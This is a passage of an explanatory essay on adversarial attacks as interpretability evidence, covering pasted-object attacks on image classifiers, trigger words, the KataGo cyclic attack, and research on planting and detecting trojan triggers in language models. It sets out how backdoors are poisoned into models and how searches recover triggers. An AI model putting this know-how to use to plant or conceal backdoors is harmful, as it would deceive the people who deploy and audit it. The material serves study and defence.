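The result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled to a length of 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula for patching requires. Working the example both ways gives:

| Direction | Output with the remainder as it is | Output with the remainder rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 1.8 | 5 |
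| Mixture of the first and second | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the accepted direction does worse than the supposed illusion, but both pass with rescaling. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two in this network, although not quite for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units would swap the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

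The disagreement about GPT-2 is mainly over the size of the effect. Patching the direction in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues, whose own work usually gives figures of around 85%, interpret this as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the model's preference is important, and three like it would reverse the answer. This is a fair defence of the measure, and the comparison with the whole block doesn't depend on how often the answer changes.

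The block may also represent the order of the names twice, in two directions whose effects normally cancel out. The patch would then have disturbed one direction and left the other intact. Wu and colleagues would count this as interesting hidden structure. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel so neatly, and the experiment with random weights supports their view. Even if such pairs exist, the direction would show what the model could be made to do, not how it normally chooses between Mary and John.

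In the residual stream, by contrast, the same search found a direction that kept most of its effect in every version of the test. This direction was also close to the one that most affects how later attention heads choose between the names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. This result matters as much as the failure because it shows that optimization does not force a search to take an unused route. Analyses of language models have likewise found that optimized text can override refusals by acting on an internal representation that ordinary refusals also use.

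## Turning an attack into a prediction that can be tested by hand

Researchers can use an attack to predict how a network will respond to an input that nobody has optimized. If optimized images suggest that a classifier links coloured balls with flies, pasting an ordinary photograph of something round and colourful into a picture should push the classifier's answer towards "fly". Testing such a prediction is one reply to an objection that applies to almost any attack, that the optimized input put the network into an abnormal state. Unlike an explanation made up afterwards, the prediction can turn out to be wrong. The method works only for patterns that a person can describe, which rules out most non-robust features.

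### Pasting in a traffic light

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used this approach on the image classifier ResNet50:

1. Take an image generator, a network that turns an internal code into a realistic picture, and search for a change to the code instead of the pixels. Such changes alter shapes and textures, which are easier to describe than noise.
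2. Insert the generated pattern into a photograph, for example as a square patch covering a sixteenth of it, and measure how strongly the classifier favours the target category.
3. Repeat this with many photographs, positions and transformations (such as blurring and rotation), and adjust the code to improve the average result.
4. If the pattern should not simply depict the target, penalize any resemblance to it.
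5. Look at several of the resulting patterns and describe in words what they have in common.
6. Paste in photographs of natural objects that fit the description, and see how the classifier responds.

Steps 1 to 4 amount to finding the change δ that minimizes

average over x, t and l of loss(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + penalty

Here x is a photograph, t is a transformation, l is a position, A is the function that inserts the pattern, and C is the classifier. The penalty is always higher for patterns with fine speckle. For "disguised" attacks, it is also lower for patterns that look realistic and that a second classifier confidently assigns to a category other than the target. Casper and colleagues left the disguise terms out of the attacks they based their pasted-object tests on, so the search could produce patterns containing parts of the target. They had to judge for themselves which patterns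 were surprising.

The patterns the search found for turning bees into flies contained coloured circles. The researchers then pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier had labelled the original photograph a bee with 55% confidence, and it labelled the edited one a fly with 97% confidence.

The association seems to depend on the bee. Images optimized to activate the "fly" output alone contained little resembling a traffic light, and a search that started from photographs of traffic lights instead of bees produced different patterns. Casper and colleagues therefore describe the mistake as linking flies with a bee and a traffic light together.

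The published examples don't show how often such predictions succeed. The researchers tested four pairs of categories, and for three of them they used only ten natural objects per attack. For each pair, they show the six photographs out of 50 where the pasted object raised the target's score most. They give average confidences for those six but not for all 50. A follow-up paper reports that the examples for the fourth pair, which were meant to make the model classify traffic lights as flies, failed.

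Trying several objects makes a lucky success more likely. If one in 50 arbitrary objects would change the model's label from "bee" to "fly", someone who tries ten has an 18% chance of finding at least one that works, even if the description is worthless. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, a 2023 study that tests such methods on trojans planted in advance, calls the early pasted-object attacks "simple proofs of concept".

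Even if the attack succeeded reliably, it would support only an association claim. The classifier computes its percentages from the differences between its scores, so different changes to the scores can produce the same percentages. In a simplified network with two categories, suppose "bee" scores 2 and "fly" scores 0, which gives 88% for "bee". If the traffic light raises the score for "fly" to 5, the result is 95% for "fly". The result is the same if the traffic light leaves that score at 0 and lowers the score for "bee" to −3, perhaps by hiding part of the bee. Anyone with access to the network can tell these cases apart by reading the scores, but would then have to find out which units changed the scores, and why.

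### Testing thousands of objects

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the choice of objects and reported success rates. They optimized patches as before, then compared the activations that the patches and 265,457 natural images produced near the end of a ResNet18. For each attack they took the 300 most similar images, leaving out any that the network ranked as likely examples of the target. They pasted each of the 300 into 50 photographs and kept the ten that raised the target's score most.

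With this method they found working objects for all nine pasted-object attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew had succeeded before. Some of those attacks had come from other networks, so at least some of the associations probably come from the training data that the networks share. They then ran a much larger set of tests:

| Natural images pasted in | Share that worked at least half the time |
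|---|---|
| 50,000 images, for pairs of easily confused categories | 6.9% |
| The best image for each of those 5,000 pairs | 19% |
| Control: pieces of photographs of the target itself | 10.4% |
| 1,000 images, for turning clothing into traffic-related objects | 0.1% |

With the same amount of screening, the selected images worked about two thirds as often as pieces of the real target, which is impressive for pictures of something else. But measuring how much the optimized patches helped would require a control with unrelated photographs, since picking the best ten of 300 would find some effective images anyway.

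The last row matters more for the argument. Between unlike categories, the optimized patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, while almost none of the natural images did. Either the collection lacked suitable objects, or much of the optimized patches' effect came from details that the natural images didn't share. If the second explanation is right, describing what a person sees in the patch would leave out much of what makes it work.

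Many of the successful images were easy to describe. Cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute both mistakes to biases in the data, and others, such as a link between red or orange cars and fiddler crabs, to the way the network represents images. Some sets of images had no clear description. Those that made the network label one breed of brown dog as another shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and any of these might have mattered. Because the method picks images by their activations, people describe what the images share only after the attack has worked. Testing that description would require pasting in new images that have only one of the shared properties.

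### Predicting an attack from the network's units

Other researchers have worked in the opposite order, first studying the network's units and then predicting what would fool it. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, recorded how the units in one layer of GoogLeNet responded to a random part of each of a million photographs. They placed similar responses close together on a map, divided the map into a grid, averaged the responses in each square, and used feature visualization to make a picture of each average. They also estimated which categories each average supported.

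To find possible attacks, the researchers compared the parts of the map that supported two similar categories. One picture that supported "great white shark" more than "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and the same activity supported "baseball". They guessed that the network used one detector for both the stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

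A third example compared "frying pan" with "wok" and found that noodles counted as evidence for "wok". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect, which fits the smaller difference the map had shown between the two categories. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often.

The researchers also tested ten sample patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant category. The patches changed the network's answer to the target category in about two in five photographs, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it did more than cover part of the original object. They warn that not every comparison produces a working patch, and that they tested only one network. Still, they had used the map to choose the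 baseball before anyone knew that it would work.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, made such descriptions more precise by writing them as logical formulas. For each unit in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognizes scenes, they searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched where the unit was strongly active. They scored each formula by

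overlap = places where the unit is active and the formula holds / places where either is true

Suppose a unit is active in 100 places, and 200 places show water, including 60 of the active ones. The score for "water" is 60/(100 + 200 − 60) = 0.25. If 90 of those 200 places show water that isn't blue, and the unit is active in 55 of the 90, the score for "water and not blue" is 55/(100 + 90 − 55) ≈ 0.41, which makes it the better description.

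One unit matched the description "water or river, and not blue", and it contributed strongly to the model's answer "swimming hole". The researchers therefore predicted that colouring the water blue would change the answer, and it changed to "grotto". Another unit contributed to the answer "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room".

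Mu and Andreas then tried the altered pictures on other networks. The blue water caused the same error in several of them, which suggests a bias in the training data. The igloo did not, so they treat that error as a quirk of the original network. Without this second test, both errors would have seemed equally good evidence about the data.

The formulas and the attacks give only a partial account of the units. Formulas with up to ten concepts had an average overlap of only 0.099, and Mu and Andreas present selected successful attacks without an overall success rate. They also warn against treating a description of a unit as proof of what causes the network's answer. The igloo might change the answer mainly through units other than the one they studied. To test this directly, one could hold the studied unit at its ordinary value, paste in the igloo and check whether the answer still changes.

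The best-known such prediction concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. According to the contributors' notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford noticed that CLIP was learning to read. When the team found that it used text to classify images, Radford suggested attacking it with written words. As the news site The Decoder reports, a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple made CLIP identify it as an iPod. Dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a unit associated with finance, and CLIP identified the dog as a piggy bank.

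Anyone with a pen can repeat the first test, and it leaves little doubt that written words influence CLIP's answers. The second is weaker evidence about a particular unit than it seems, because we would expect much the same result just from knowing that CLIP reads text. Rewording the category descriptions also makes the errors much less common, so CLIP's preference for "iPod" over "apple" doesn't show that it has lost the information that the object is an apple.

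### Trigger words and quirks in the data

Mu and Andreas also studied a network that decides whether one sentence entails another. One of its units responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the network towards the answer "contradiction". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered "contradiction". Wallace and colleagues had already identified the same word through word counts and a trigger search on different networks, so the association is unlikely to be an artefact of any one method.

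The triggers rarely worked in the opposite direction. The best ones lowered accuracy on contradictions by only about 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the network. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the networks rely on shared words to predict entailment, and a fixed trigger can't make an arbitrary pair of sentences share more words. Mu and Andreas found a unit in their own network that responded to high overlap and favoured "entailment", which supports this explanation. To test it by hand, someone could add words from the first sentence to the second without making the second follow from the first.

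Word statistics were a poorer explanation of attacks on a model that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Placing "new york" at the start of the paragraph, with the right words around it, made the model give that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. Some of those surrounding words rarely or never occur near real answers. When Wallace and colleagues built triggers from words that often occur near real answers, the best of twenty worked only slightly better than the target answer alone.

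Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" by hand and keeping the rest of the trigger raised the success rate to 49.2%, so the effect of the surrounding words did not depend on that particular answer. When every question was cut down to its question word, the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". This suggests that the model selects a phrase of the right type, such as a place for "where". But a model that receives only the word "where" has little other information to use, so the near-perfect rates don't show how much it relies on this shortcut when it has the whole question.

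Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, compared several ways of choosing three words that make a model misjudge whether a film review is positive:

| How they chose the words | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Frequent words from reviews of the opposite kind | 38.1% | 44.2% |
| Random words, keeping those that caused the most error | 11.3% | 20.3% |
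| Gradient search | 8.6% | 9.3% |

For positive reviews, trying random words worked nearly as well as following the gradient, so the gradient search's success doesn't show that it found something rare or hidden. The frequent words did worse, but this is a weak test of the data's influence because they included "much" and "characters", which are common but not typical of negative reviews, whereas the searches chose words such as "lifeless", which express an opinion and might change the correct answer.

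*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) targets a model that finds unfair clauses in terms of service. Words strongly associated with fair clauses in the training data worked as triggers, though less well than optimized ones. Finding these words required no access to the model, so their effect is a prediction from the data. The optimized words could work better because of subtler patterns in the data or because of quirks of the model, and we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

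### A weakness that Go players can exploit

A striking test by hand comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo. They used KataGo's network to predict its replies but did not inspect its weights. This training optimized a way of playing, and each game was a new input.

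The first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, training produced another, the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the ring.

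This attack won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacking program loses to amateurs, so it doesn't beat KataGo by playing good Go.

Human experts then learned the strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs consistently. This is stronger evidence than one success with a pasted object, because a person has to adapt the strategy to a new position at every move. The strategy would work only if its description captured something general about the programs' mistakes.

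Go players have also described the failure more precisely by drawing positions themselves. KataGo consistently misjudges positions in which the surrounding stones form a closed ring. If a cut breaks the ring but the inner stones remain surrounded, the problem disappears. This comparison changes one property and keeps most of the figure, as Geier's wavy version of the Hermann grid does. It suggests that the closed ring matters, but it doesn't support any particular account of how the network evaluates the ring.

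One early hypothesis was that convolutional networks caused the weakness. These networks combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer, so they might mishandle a group that loops back on itself, and all the programs known to be vulnerable used them. To test this, the researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. According to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program played just below superhuman level and still lost to the original cyclic attack, so convolution can't be necessary for the weakness.

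A likelier cause is that these programs learn mainly by playing against themselves, and such rings rarely occur in those games. But adding examples to the training data has not solved the problem. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 65% of games against a KataGo that had trained on cyclic positions. After KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data, another version won 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The new attacks used rings with different shapes inside them. These shapes hardly affect the best play, and people handle them easily. KataGo may have learned to deal with particular shapes without learning a general rule for rings, but we can't tell from the win rates what it computes instead.

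Finding out would require looking inside the network, perhaps with a probe, a small classifier that reads a judgement such as "this group is safe" from the activations. But a probe may not be enough. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studied models that had learned another board game from lists of moves, and used probes to read the board position from their activations. Making the probe misread the board was not a good way to cause illegal moves, as it should have been if the models chose their moves using the same information. The changes that most affected the probe were nearly at right angles to those that most affected the next move. In one test, fewer than half of the models' illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read, for 22 of 24 combinations of training data and method. So even if a probe read "safe" from KataGo's activations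 just before KataGo lost a ring, KataGo might not have used that judgement to choose its move.

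## Whether the search finds a cause that is known in advance

Nobody knows exactly why KataGo misjudges rings of stones, so researchers can't check an explanation of its losses against a known cause. They can avoid this problem by causing an error themselves. They plant a trojan, which links a pattern in a network's input (the trigger) to an output, and then check whether an optimized input reveals the trigger to someone who doesn't know it. In a test with images, people who saw the optimized pictures usually failed to pick out the trigger. In a test with text, the best search almost always found strings that produced the planted outputs, but those strings hardly resembled the triggers.

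### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

The image test comes from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. The researchers trained a ResNet50 further on photographs, after changing a few of them to plant twelve trojans of three types:

| Type | How they planted it | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 photographs and changed the label | 92–98% |
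| Style | Redrew 1 in 3,000 photographs in a texture such as wood grain and changed the label | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Changed the label of about 1 in 1,500 photographs that already contained a certain object | 31–43% |

One natural-feature trojan made the network label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. The extra training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

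The researchers then tried nine ways of building inputs that produce the planted outputs. Seven already existed: a method designed to reconstruct trojans, four versions of feature visualization, patches optimized pixel by pixel, and the feature-level attack that Casper and colleagues had used to find the link between traffic lights and flies. The two new ones were a variant of that attack that retrains the image generator to produce many patterns, and a search through natural images. Each method made 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that best achieved that method's objective.

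A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants tried to choose the trigger from eight options, so a random guess had a 12.5% chance of being right.

No method led people to the right answer more than half the time. If people who didn't recognize the trigger guessed, and one in eight of them guessed correctly, a score of 50% would mean that only about 43% had recognized it. Someone investigating a real network would also have no list of answers to choose from. The two feature-level attacks and the natural-image search did best, along with one version of feature visualization applied to the output unit. None of the methods worked for style trojans. The group that saw all the pictures scored slightly higher than the others, but the difference was not statistically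 significant.

Visualizing units inside the network did not help much. The researchers doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer, found the ten units that raised the planted output most, and made pictures for those. People learned less from these pictures than from ones made for the output itself. The researchers suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern of activity across many units, and that pictures of single units add distracting features mostly unrelated to the trigger.

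The natural-image search is called SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". It is the automated pasting method that Casper and colleagues had used on untampered classifiers, which replaces optimized patches with photographs that produce similar activations. Before comparing the activations, it gives each unit a weight:

weight = 1 − (standard deviation across the patches / mean across the patches), or 0 if this is negative

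A unit whose activation averages 2 gets a weight of 0.75 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and a weight of 0 if it is 3. The comparison therefore depends mostly on what the successful patches have in common.

SNAFUE leaves out photographs that the network ranks as likely examples of the target. With a natural-feature trojan, this rule might discard photographs of the trigger, because a network that has learned to label forks as cicadas may well rank "cicada" highly for a photograph of a fork.

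### A thousand triggers in a language model

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition. The organizers planted 1,000 trojans in a language model, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Competitors received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

Two scores based on BLEU measured their success. BLEU ranges from 0 to 1. It rises as two texts share more words and short runs of words, and falls if the scored text is too short.

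- *Recall* measures how closely the submitted triggers resemble the planted ones. For each planted trigger, it takes the highest BLEU score among the strings submitted for that target, then averages these scores. If a target had two planted triggers, with best matches of 0.3 and 0.1, recall would be 0.2.
- The *reverse-engineered attack success rate* measures whether the submitted triggers work. It is the average BLEU score between what the model writes after a submitted trigger and the target string.

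| Method | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger search of Wallace and colleagues | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not given |

The winning team used a version of greedy coordinate gradient, a token-swapping search guided by the gradient. It produced the target strings almost perfectly, but its recall was no better than random sentences could achieve through accidental overlaps. In a later thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) puts the random baseline at about 0.14, which would still leave the team's recall less than 0.03 above random.

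The enormous number of possible triggers, to which Maloyan attributes the gap, can't be the whole explanation. If only the planted triggers produced a target, a search that produced it almost every time would have found them. Many unplanted strings must also work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If one in 10⁴⁰ of them produced a given target, there would be about ten million working triggers, and the organizers planted only ten.

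Maloyan and colleagues found direct evidence that the search objective didn't favor the planted strings. In the models from the competition's first phase, small changes to a planted trigger often made it better at producing the target, so a search that started from the planted trigger would have moved away from it. The organizers tried to fix this for the final phase, but the planted triggers were still not consistently better than slightly changed versions of them. Geirhos and colleagues' theorem is about how little a function's highest and lowest points reveal about the rest of it, but here the planted trigger often wasn't even a high point.

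However, planting the triggers did have some effect on the searches. One team found that a search for one target finished much faster if it started from a trigger planted for a different target, even when the two targets had nothing obvious in common. Fine-tuning may have given the planted triggers some shared property that also makes other strings effective.

Other poisoned models also respond to triggers that nobody planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off the planted behaviour. In *Patronus* (2025), a search found unintended triggers for several models. The paper suggests that training with several triggers at once gave combinations of those triggers an internal representation similar to that of the unintended ones.

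A search can also miss the known cause when there is no trojan. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) took ordinary prompts and searched for the string that made the model's responses to each one as likely as possible. Many of the prompts had an unintelligible "evil twin" that led to similar responses and also worked on other models. Someone who saw only the responses and found the twin would have a prompt that works, but would be wrong about what the user had typed.

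Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, tried to separate planted triggers from other effective strings by editing each string slightly. They expected planted triggers to keep working after a change of capital letters or an added punctuation mark, and other strings to stop working. For larger edits, such as adding a harmless instruction at the end, they wrote in one passage that they expected planted triggers to keep working and in another that they expected them to fail.

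### Using signals from inside the model

Newer methods recover planted text much more often because they also use information about how planted triggers differ from other strings, which the output alone doesn't provide.

In one example from *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a harmless-looking three-word phrase that made a language model used as a classifier judge negative film reviews to be positive. A search for single words that push the model towards "positive" mostly found words with a positive meaning, such as "effective". One of the planted words ranked only 830th among about 30,000 tokens.

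To remove the ordinary positive words, the researchers added a penalty. They measured how the model's internal activations differ between negative and positive reviews, then penalized words that move the activations in that direction. The score, where lower is better, is

J = M + λC

Here M is how strongly the model still favours the correct label after the word is added, C is how closely the word aligns with the ordinary difference between the two kinds of review, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 50, "effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 ≈ 16.6, and the planted word scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 ≈ 5.8. The planted word rose to second place.

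The researchers then tested whole phrases on a larger model that sorted questions into seven topics. They poisoned ten copies of the model in one way and ten in another, planting 30 tokens in each set. The search recovered 25 tokens in one set and all 30 in the other. Without the penalty, it recovered 5 and 8.

These good results depend on the assumption that a planted trigger works differently from ordinary evidence for the target. When Li and colleagues instead planted a phrase made of two strongly positive words, the method detected none of the ten poisoned models. The planted link had also spread to other positive words, which worked as triggers a median of 42% of the time, compared with 13% in models with the harmless-looking phrase.

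Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, took advantage of the fact that language models memorize some of their training data:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Poisoned models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data.
2. Repeat this with 510 different settings and collect the fragments that occur most often.
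3. Put each fragment in front of some ordinary questions and rank it by three signals. After a real trigger, the model's attention to it from the rest of the prompt is low, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual one.
4. Test whether any of the ten best fragments changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The method found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on clean models. The average similarity between the reconstructed and planted triggers ranged from 0.65 to 1.00 across model families, where 1 means identical. The researchers also tested six models that had learned to write insecure code. They recovered most or all of the trigger in four models and missed it entirely in a fifth. In the sixth, they found a trigger that worked but did not resemble the planted one.

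Most of the improvement over the 2023 competition probably comes from the first two steps. The method chooses among pieces of text that the model has memorized rather than searching all the strings that might work, so its success is weak evidence that optimization alone can find the cause of a behaviour. The method also depends on the model having memorized the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorization in a model they had poisoned themselves.

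The researchers' own method looks for the subject that sets off a hidden behaviour, not for an exact string. They train a clean model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. In one case, the trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and related prompts that did not set off the behaviour scored 3.7 above. These scores could point an investigator towards the right subject. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of related prompts in the test set, because they reasoned that any large collection would contain some.

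Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted model and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token. Raw scores are nearly useless, because even two unrelated, clean fine-tuned models rank tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean models:

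z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose one token scores 10, with a clean average of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 1. Another token scores only 4, but its clean average is 2 and its standard deviation is 0.25, so its z is 8 and it ranks higher.

In 14 of 14 ordinary poisoned models, the top-ranked token was part of the planted trigger. The tests covered only small models, and an attacker who knew the formula could defeat the method during training without weakening the trojan. The trojan also still worked 97% of the time after every weight the method had read was restored to its value in the trusted model. Khilar concludes that the method finds a correlate of the trigger and not the mechanism behind it. A search can therefore correctly identify a planted trigger and still support only a claim about association,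 not one about mechanism.

### How far planted triggers can stand in for natural causes

These tests treat the planted trigger as the right answer, but researchers know only what they put in the training data, and the model may have learned something broader or narrower. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random pieces of a five-token trigger on several models. In a small Gemma model, a single token activated the planted behaviour about half the time, and one punctuation mark from the trigger was enough. Other models needed more of the trigger. A search that returned only that punctuation mark would have found something true about what the Gemma model had learned, but BLEU would multiply the result's score by e^(1−5), or about 0.02, because it was one token long instead of five.

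This weakens the competition's evidence against optimized inputs, but it can't explain the whole result. The best search had no better recall than random sentences, so it didn't reliably recover even pieces of the triggers.

Planted links may also differ from those a network learns in ordinary training. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* notes that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be easier to find than natural faults. If so, the poor results in that test suggest that the methods would struggle with natural faults too. But an arbitrary string that a model saw in a few poisoned examples is also unlike a natural regularity, such as the link between "nobody" and contradiction. That link shows up in simple word counts, and people can test it by writing new sentences. A search that fails to recover a planted string might still find a pattern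 of that kind.

Qin, Hua and colleagues compared planted and natural links in a 2025 progress report. They trained three models to give a fixed response whenever a prompt was about a certain subject, such as fruit. They searched for changes to the model's internal activations that produced the response, and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features those changes resembled. Their best method recovered the subject for all three models. In one case, the person running the search knew the response but not the subject.

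Qin and colleagues next tested facts that an unmodified Llama model had learned in ordinary training. If the model answers "Phobos and Deimos" when someone asks for two moons, the features behind that answer should include one for Mars. The search found changes that produced the answer, but the features that most resembled those changes were unrelated to Mars. A simpler method did list a feature for Martian minerals in its top ten, but only at one of the three layers tested, and among unrelated features. Success with planted links therefore did not reliably carry over to natural ones. Qin and colleagues say that natural links may be harder to reconstruct, or that their methods may not be robust enough.

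Research on the internal workings of trojans gives mixed evidence about how artificial they are. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with planted triggers that switch the output to another language. They listed the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in representing the output language. The lists shared three to six heads, or 18% to 43% of the distinct heads on the two lists combined. The researchers conclude that the trigger takes over existing parts of the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model from the same family and found that the trigger's signal travels through directions that the model's ordinary language processing does not interfere with. Both findings could be right if the trigger uses some of the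 same heads as ordinary language processing but different directions in their activations.

Defenders of optimized inputs can also reply, correctly, that a trigger nobody planted is still a fact about the model. For security, that may be all that matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, since a partial one can reveal that someone has tampered with the model. An attacker also doesn't care whether a string works because of poisoned data or by accident.

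But that defends only the sensitivity claim. To argue that an unplanted trigger is evidence about the planting, researchers could test the same string on the model from before the trojan was added. If the string already produced the target, the model had that weakness all along. If it worked only afterwards, the planting must have helped create the weakness, even if the string looks nothing like the planted trigger.

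### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is weak evidence that a network has no fault. The style trojans worked on at least 82% of photographs, yet none of the nine methods made them recognizable. In the text competition, the public version of greedy coordinate gradient had a success rate of 0.068, while the winning team reached 0.987 with a search of the same kind. Someone who had tried only the public version might have concluded that the targets were hard to produce.

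Gradient masking is a common reason for such failures. A network's gradients are missing or misleading, so a search that relies on them misses an effective attack. Suppose a classifier rounds its input to the nearest 0.1, multiplies it by 10, and answers "cat" if the result is above 5.5. An input of 0.52 rounds to 0.5 and scores 5. Adding 0.05 gives 0.57, which rounds to 0.6 and scores 6, so this small change is a successful attack. PGD can't find it because rounding makes the score flat around 0.52, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves.

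The solution is to keep the rounding when computing the score but ignore it when computing the gradient. The slope is then 10, and the search moves the input up to 0.57. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed this technique and others like it in 2018. They examined nine defences against adversarial examples recently presented at a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Their attacks defeated six completely and the other partly. Earlier attacks had failed because the gradients were unhelpful, and the defences' designers had taken those failures as evidence of robustness.

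The search is probably at fault if it fails either of two checks. An attack that uses the gradient should do at least as well as one that doesn't, because it has more information. And if the attacker can change the image without limit, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another category.

Some trojans may be impossible to find by any practical search. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network and under standard types of cryptographic assumption, someone who sets a network's weights directly can hide a trojan from every efficient method of inspection. Those proofs don't cover trojans that an attacker can plant only by training on poisoned data, as in all the tests described here.

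Researchers can make a failed search more informative by checking that it would have found a similar fault. Li and colleagues do something similar when they set up their method, planting a known nonsense trigger in copies of the suspect model and then choosing the layer and penalty size that best detect it. If the search finds only the known trigger, that is reasonable evidence against another trigger of the same kind, but much weaker evidence against a different kind, such as the pair of strongly positive words that their method missed.

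## Whether the same error means the same mechanism

Researchers who can't check an explanation against a planted cause often compare errors instead. But whether a person and a network make the same mistake doesn't reliably show whether they work in the same way. Even within human vision, a person's susceptibility to one illusion is usually a poor predictor of their susceptibility to another. Some AI models also give the answer people give to an illusion even when the picture has been changed so that it no longer contains the illusion.

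### Whether one cause lies behind many illusions

People differ in how strongly an illusion affects them. If one mechanism produced many illusions and varied in strength between people, anyone strongly affected by one illusion should be strongly affected by the rest. Cretenoud, Karimpur and colleagues (2019), in *Factors underlying visual illusions are illusion-specific but not feature-specific*, tested this on three datasets. Participants adjusted one part of a figure until it seemed to match another, and their error measured the illusion's strength. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, a disc among small discs looks larger than an equal disc among large ones, so people who adjust the second disc to match the first make it too large.

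| People | What the researchers varied | Correlations above 0.3 within an illusion | Correlations above 0.3 between illusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 19 versions of the Ebbinghaus figure | 145 of 171 | – |
| 21 | Ten illusions, each in four combinations of colour and contrast | 60 of 60 | 193 of 720 |
| 20 | Five illusions, each at four angles | 29 of 30 | 26 of 160 |

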